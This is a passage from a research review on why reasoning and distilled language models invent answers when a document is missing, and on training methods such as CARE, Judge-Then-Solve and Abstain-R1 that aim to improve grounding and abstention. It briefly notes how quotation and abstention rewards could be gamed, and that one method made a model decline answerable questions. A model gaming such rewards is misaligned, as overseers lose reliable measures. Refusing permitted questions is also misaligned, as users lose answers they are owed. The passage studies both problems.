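The average of the two scores fell in all five distilled models tested. Both scores rose in all four pairs whose reasoning model was trained with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence for that recipe than it looks, because only the GLM 32B comparison uses the reasoning model's starting point. The R1 comparison uses the finished V3, and the Qwen3-32B comparison switches thinking on and off in the same model.

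Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found more errors after both kinds of training. They compared R1 with V3, the reasoning model QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four smaller DeepSeek students with their instruction-tuned counterparts. The reasoning models made more errors on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, where a judge model rates the truth of each answer, and on a part of HaluEval where the tested model picks the correct one of two answers.

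R1 recalls more facts than V3 on the tests by Yao and colleagues but gives more false answers on those by Li and Ng. Both results could be right, because recalling an obscure fact and rejecting a plausible falsehood are different skills. Li and Ng attribute the false answers to reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. They argue that a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no reward, and so no signal about how to improve. This cannot directly explain errors in DeepSeek's distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning.

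Closed-book results help show how often poor grounding leads to wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a share q of questions whose document is missing, and a share r of those answers are correct. It then answers a share q(1 − r) of the questions incorrectly. FailSafeQA mainly measures q, while closed-book tests provide evidence about r. A distilled model that answers more often and recalls less has a higher q and a lower r, so it gives more wrong answers.

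These recall tests give little evidence about whether a model will use a document it is given. The distilled DeepSeek models recalled fewer facts than their starting models in most of these tests, but answered more questions correctly when given up to 80 documents. Yao and colleagues removed the passages that originally came with TriviaQA. Retesting the same models with those passages restored would show how much each model gains from a document.

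Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found none showing that a single change to training or use, with everything else held constant, both improved reasoning and made a model less factual. Studies such as the one by Yao and colleagues compare whole training pipelines, which differ in data, rewards and methods at once. Yu, Li and colleagues note that the lack of stricter evidence leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning is harmless.

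The Yale experiment, which came out after that review, controls the training much better. It still falls short of the survey's standard because it measures accuracy on document questions but does not test reasoning separately. In that experiment, showing the teacher the decisive passage cut bypass by 21.0 points, a larger effect than adding reasoning traces to answer-only training, which raised it by 5.9.

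### Training models to quote the document

Several methods use the reasoning trace to improve grounding. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARE, which trains a model to copy relevant passages from the supplied text into its trace. The retrieval is "native" because the model selects the passages itself, without a separate search system.

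CARE begins with distillation. DeepSeek-R1 answers questions from HotpotQA, whose creators labelled the sentences that support each answer. The researchers keep traces that reach the right answer, have DeepSeek-V3 work the labelled sentences into them, and put markers around each quotation. After fine-tuning on 7,739 of these examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

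0.7 × answer accuracy + 0.1 × correct format + 0.2 × quotation.

The model gets the quotation part of the reward if it uses the markers and everything between them appears in the supplied text. The reward doesn't check whether a quotation is relevant, so a model could get this part by copying a useless sentence.

On CofCA, a set of questions about altered Wikipedia passages, CARE raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 48.1 to 61.8, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 58.4 to 64.6, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 64.4 to 67.8. The researchers also removed parts of the method from the Qwen 7B version:

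| Training | 2WikiMultiHopQA | CofCA (altered passages) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning only | 61.5 | 59.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, no quotation reward | 70.6 | 57.3 |
| With quotation reward | 70.7 | 60.6 |
| Full method, with harder questions added gradually | 70.1 | 64.6 |

Without the quotation reward, training greatly improved answers about ordinary passages but slightly lowered the score on altered ones. This resembles the separation in the Yale study, though the 1.1-point drop could be due to chance. The quotation reward raised the CofCA score by 3.3 points but barely affected answers to the ordinary questions. Every question in these tests has an answer in the text, so the results do not show whether quoting also helps a model detect that a document is missing.

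Other methods reward a model for using evidence in each reasoning step. In Li and Ng's method, a language model scores each sentence of the trace 1 if the supplied evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. Training then encourages supported sentences and discourages contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is right. *FaithRL* (2026) also rewards supported steps, and aims to avoid the excessive refusals that some methods for reducing hallucination cause.

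Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, apply the idea to search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and reason about the results. Search-R1, which earned rewards only for correct final answers, properly used the retrieved text in 56% of its reasoning steps on HotpotQA, according to a judge model. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning raised this measure by about 14% over a comparable Search-R1 model and also increased the number of correct answers.

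## What reasoning traces and internal signals show

A model that invents a sales figure after a failed upload may have failed to detect that the report is missing, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. Researchers have tried to distinguish these errors by reading reasoning traces and measuring models' internal activity, mostly on math problems that lack a necessary fact. Distilled models make both errors. A prompt can largely stop a model from answering when it has detected that information is missing, but it does less to improve detection. There is weaker evidence for a separate explanation, that long traces make a model rely less on the document.

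### Noticing without abstaining

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, had a judge model read the traces. In one of their problems, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices. The question is how many slices remain, which depends on how many there were at the start. The judge recorded whether the model recognised that something was missing (detection) and whether its final reply declined to answer (abstention). The main measure is abstention given detection:

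A@D = (number of replies that detect and abstain) / (number of replies that detect)

The questions came from a set of problems with missing premises and from four parts of AbstentionBench, covering history, mathematics, science and medicine. The results for unanswerable questions were:

| Model | Detected | Abstained | Abstention given detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
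| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |

Gu and colleagues' figures imply that models fail to notice missing information more often than they notice it and answer anyway, although the researchers emphasise the second problem. They checked 200 abstentions by hand and found that the model had detected the missing information in every one. The distilled model's failures therefore fall into two groups. It showed no sign of noticing on 54.7% of the questions, and it noticed but answered anyway on 26.7%. Not noticing accounted for about two-thirds of its failures, compared with 60% for the Qwen3 model.

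The first group may be too large, because a model can register something without writing it down. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. Two of the smaller DeepSeek students often reasoned to the suggested option without acknowledging the cue. A model might likewise register that a fact is missing without mentioning it in its reasoning trace.

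### Signals inside the model

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for knowledge that a model's final answer doesn't show. They tested three DeepSeek students and two Qwen3 models on SUM, a set of mathematics problems that its creators had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key fact. The prompt forbade unstated assumptions and offered "I don't know" as an answer. Even so, the smaller students rarely used it:

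| Model | Correct abstention | Invented answer | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

The paper calls the last category "cognitive fixation". The model keeps rephrasing the problem or trying new approaches until it runs out of tokens, sometimes after recognising that the problem has no answer.

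These unfinished traces are further evidence that FailSafeQA's output limit may have lowered the students' grounding scores. On simpler word problems, the Llama 8B student averaged 1,829 tokens when the problem had no answer and 613 when it had one. The Qwen 14B student's averages were much closer, at 539 and 384 tokens, so the limit may have affected some students more than others.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the model had recognized that a question was unanswerable, even when it didn't end up saying so. They interrupted failed reasoning traces and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could correctly abstain when interrupted. This evidence is weaker than it seems if one correct abstention per trace is enough to count. A model that replied "I don't know" at random 5% of the time would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of doing so at least once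 in 20 attempts. The researchers also asked the model why the question was unanswerable. It often gave the right reason, but it could infer from the wording of the request that there was no answer.

They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For an activation vector x, a probe with weights θ estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable as

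p = σ(θ · x), where σ, as before, converts any number into a probability.

The probes' training data came from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. The probes' predictions, averaged over the tokens written so far, became more accurate as the trace went on, and most exceeded 80% accuracy by the end, where guessing would give 50%. The activations contain information about whether a question has an answer, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses that information. By the end of a trace, the probe may also be detecting the effects of what the model has already written, such as a remark that a value is undefined.

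### A reminder in the middle of the trace

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that gives better evidence about causes because it is an intervention. It has two stages and leaves the model's weights unchanged. First, a probe monitors the trace. Then, if the probe's estimate passes a threshold, the system inserts a warning that the question may lack information, with an instruction to stop and reply "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on anything missing. The system also ends the reasoning early.

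| DeepSeek student | Abstention, before | Abstention, after | Accuracy on answerable problems, before | Accuracy on answerable problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| Qwen 14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

After the intervention, the Llama 8B student correctly explained what was wrong with 53.2% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14.4%, so it clearly had the ability to find many of these flaws. The paper's title makes the stronger claim that the model already knew. The improvement does not show this, because the inserted instruction told the model that there were signs of missing information, and that warning came from a probe trained on labelled examples.

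The researchers also tested the parts of the intervention separately. Telling the model that it might need to abstain helped more than ending its trace early. The instruction alone raised the Llama 8B student's abstention to 43.3%, while the early stop alone raised it only to 26.1%. The early stop alone also increased invented answers from 27.8% to 33.4%. Some traces that would have gone on indefinitely ended in an invented answer instead.

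### Training a model to judge before solving

Gu and colleagues trained models to decide whether a question has an answer before trying to solve it. In their method, Judge-Then-Solve, the model lists the information it has, checks whether anything is missing and writes a verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and decline. Training began with 1,091 worked examples and continued with reinforcement learning. The reward gave one point for following the format, one for a reply that matched the verdict, and one for a correct answer or a justified abstention. The model lost a point for declining an answerable question. An adjustment of at most 0.1 either way favoured shorter replies when the model had wrongly answered and longer ones when it had failed to solve an answerable problem.

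They compared this method with a prompt that told the model to check for missing information first, and with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome. The results for the 14B distilled model were:

| Method | Detected | Abstained | Abstention given detection | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% | 91.8% |
| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% | 89.1% |
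| Outcome reward | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |

The prompt raised detection by only 11 points, but it more than doubled the rate of abstention once a problem was detected. Answering after noticing a problem is therefore largely a default that an instruction can change, which fits the improvement from AbstentionBench's system prompt. Nearly all the failures that remained with the prompt occurred because the problem went unnoticed. Judge-Then-Solve reduced those failures as well.

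The final 99.8% partly reflects the format, which requires the model to stop as soon as it writes "unanswerable". The increase in detection is more informative, but it did not fully carry over to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, where detection was 72.9% after Judge-Then-Solve and 72.8% with the prompt alone. The training also made the distilled model too cautious. It attempted every answerable question before training but declined 7.6% of them afterwards.

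### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

A model can get a high abstention score by replying "I don't know" without identifying why the question is unanswerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, designed a reward to discourage this. For an unanswerable question, the model gets 0.3 for abstaining and another 0.7 if a verifier model confirms that it named the right missing information. For an answerable question, it gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". In both cases, it gets an extra point for following the format.

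They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. It first imitated about 4,600 reasoning traces and answers written by DeepSeek-V3, then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. They also tested versions without parts of this training:

| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and named what was missing | Correct on answerable questions |
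|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Original model, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| Imitation only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| Both, no unanswerable examples | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% |

Without unanswerable examples, the same kind of training almost eliminated abstention. This experiment directly supports the idea that DeepSeek's students answer too readily because their training data contained so few unanswerable questions. A developer might accept the problem because the version trained without unanswerable examples was 10 points more accurate on answerable questions than the full version.

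The version trained only by imitation is a small example of reasoning distillation, and its abstention rate rose from 9.4% to 51.9%. A student model can evidently learn to abstain by copying a teacher's traces, as long as some of those traces end in abstention. The weakness in the student models may therefore come more from DeepSeek's choice of training examples than from distillation itself.

After reinforcement learning alone, the model abstained often but rarely named the missing information, so abstention is poor evidence of understanding. However, when the original model was given a prompt with five examples, only one of them unanswerable, it named the missing information in 44.4% of cases. It must already have had much of the necessary ability.

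The table's questions come mostly from the same sources as the examples used for imitation, and the gains were smaller on two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues did not use in training. Abstention on those rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, which abstained less often than DeepSeek-V3 on all three benchmarks. On the main one, R1 abstained 52.2% of the time and V3 58.4%, but when R1 did abstain, it named the missing information 89% of the time, slightly more often than V3.

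Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain even if its initial training damaged something else, so fixing the failure this way does not alone identify the original cause. The version trained without unanswerable examples is stronger evidence, because removing them from the data reproduces the failure.

### From mathematics to documents

A mathematics problem that is missing a fact is usually only a few sentences long, and a model that tries to solve it will soon need that fact. An empty upload should be at least as easy to notice. If a model invents a figure when the upload is empty, it may well be answering out of habit, and a reminder could help a good deal.

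Missing information is harder for a model to notice in a wrong or incomplete annual report than in a mathematics problem. The model has to search thousands of tokens to establish that a figure is absent, and a similar figure may look like the answer. In RefusalBench, models answered questions with missing information far more often when they had ten passages than when they had one. Models probably make a larger share of their errors with long documents because they don't notice that information is missing. If so, reminders would help less than they do with mathematics problems, and a probe trained on mathematics might not detect the missing information at all.

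The two training studies include some material closer to documents. Gu and colleagues trained mostly on mathematics but tested on other subjects, including medical questions that lack the patient's details. Liang and colleagues included reading comprehension. Both studies pool these questions with others in their main results, so the results do not show how well the training works on documents specifically.

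A model can score well on accuracy without using the documents it is given. *Beyond Correctness* evaluated search agents and found that one, DeSA-7B, answered questions about as well as its competitors, but its reasoning followed the retrieved text less closely. Applying Gu and colleagues' judge to the DeepSeek students' traces from FailSafeQA would give more direct evidence, because it could show how often each student identified a report as missing or irrelevant but answered anyway.

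### Do long traces draw a model away from its document?

Every token in a trace puts more text between the document and the final answer. If a model attends less to distant text, a long trace could make it less able to use the document's contents. Distilled models would be especially vulnerable to this if their answers depend heavily on their traces.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked models for an immediate answer to multiple-choice questions, then let them reason and compared the two answers. The distilled models changed their answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. The changes often corrected a mistake. But the distilled models were very uncertain at the start, and a model whose first answer was a random guess among four options would change it 75% of the time. The result may mean that distilled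 models have little idea of the answer before they reason, rather than that their traces override something they know. The questions came without documents, and the three groups of models differ in more than how they learned to reason.

Measurements of attention give mixed support. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models obey requirements such as a word limit. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 of 14 models, including the Qwen 7B student, whose score fell from 30.9 to 25.1. In a small instruction-tuned model, reasoning usually reduced attention from the final answer to the words stating the requirements, and the drop was larger where reasoning had hurt the result.

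That link between attention and failure is a correlation. Attention weights add up to one across all the earlier text, so the share for any phrase tends to shrink as the text grows, whether or not the model is using that phrase less. Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the length of the reasoning and how well models followed the instructions, which counts against the simplest version of the idea, that longer reasoning by itself causes the failures.

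Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, avoided the problem with attention weights by measuring attention scores before the model converts them to shares. They inserted meaningless line breaks between a conclusion in a model's trace and its final answer. Increasing the distance by 40% reduced attention to the conclusion by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and 3.3% in Gemma 4 31B. The researchers changed the distance directly, so the added distance caused the drop.

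They also had models periodically restate their main conclusions near the end of the trace. This raised accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and test, by 1.65 points on average. The models included the Qwen 7B and 32B students, and the 32B student had the largest gain, 9.2 points on programming problems. But these experiments concern how a model uses its own conclusions, not how it uses a supplied document.

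The closest test on supplied text is *RecaLLM* (2026), which gives models 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of key-value pairs and compares how well they retrieve a value directly and after reasoning. Retrieval was substantially worse after reasoning at every length, although the models still did well at the mathematics in the test. They often produced a wrong value even when the researchers supplied the correct key and the exact words before the value, so the main difficulty was copying the value rather than deciding what to look for.

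This experiment shows that reasoning can interfere with retrieval, but the effect may depend on what the trace contains. In the counting study by Shan and colleagues, traces that listed the relevant records helped, and distilled models did well with many documents when they went through the documents one by one. When a trace copies the evidence early, the model has less need to return to the document later.

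Long, irrelevant text in the prompt can also shorten the trace. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare before mathematics and science problems. On a set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's traces shrank from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. To test whether the extra text was responsible, the researchers took nearly finished traces from Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases without the extra text and 46% with 16,000 tokens of it. With the extra text, it also used words such as "wait" and "but" less often, which suggests that it was checking its work less.

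Restoring trace length did not fully solve the problem. An Olmo 3 model fine-tuned on examples with irrelevant text wrote traces of nearly normal length, but irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning. Rodionov and colleagues did not test any DeepSeek students. If the effect applies to them, a long annual report could make them check less carefully whether the report contains the answer, which is a different problem from overlong traces.

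Reasoning can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one when no document is supplied. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models closed-book questions with thinking mode on and off. In the 8B model, thinking corrected a wrong answer on 11.7% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 7.5%, or about one in seven of those the model had answered correctly without thinking. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. To reduce such errors, Wang and colleagues train on responses from both modes together, so that a trace earns less credit when the model does better without it.

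The distance a trace adds between the document and the answer is at best a partial explanation for grounding failures. It should matter little with a long report. If a fact is 12,500 tokens from the end of the prompt, a trace of 1,500 tokens makes it only 12% more distant. Distance should matter most when the passage is short and the trace is long, yet in the general-knowledge test in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, R1 wrote long traces about short irrelevant passages and still nearly always declined to answer. The DeepSeek students did worst on FailSafeQA when the upload failed, and in that case there was no document to be distant from. A long trace could still weaken an instruction to use only the document, but in AbstentionBench's experiment, longer traces lowered abstention on some sets of problems and not on others.
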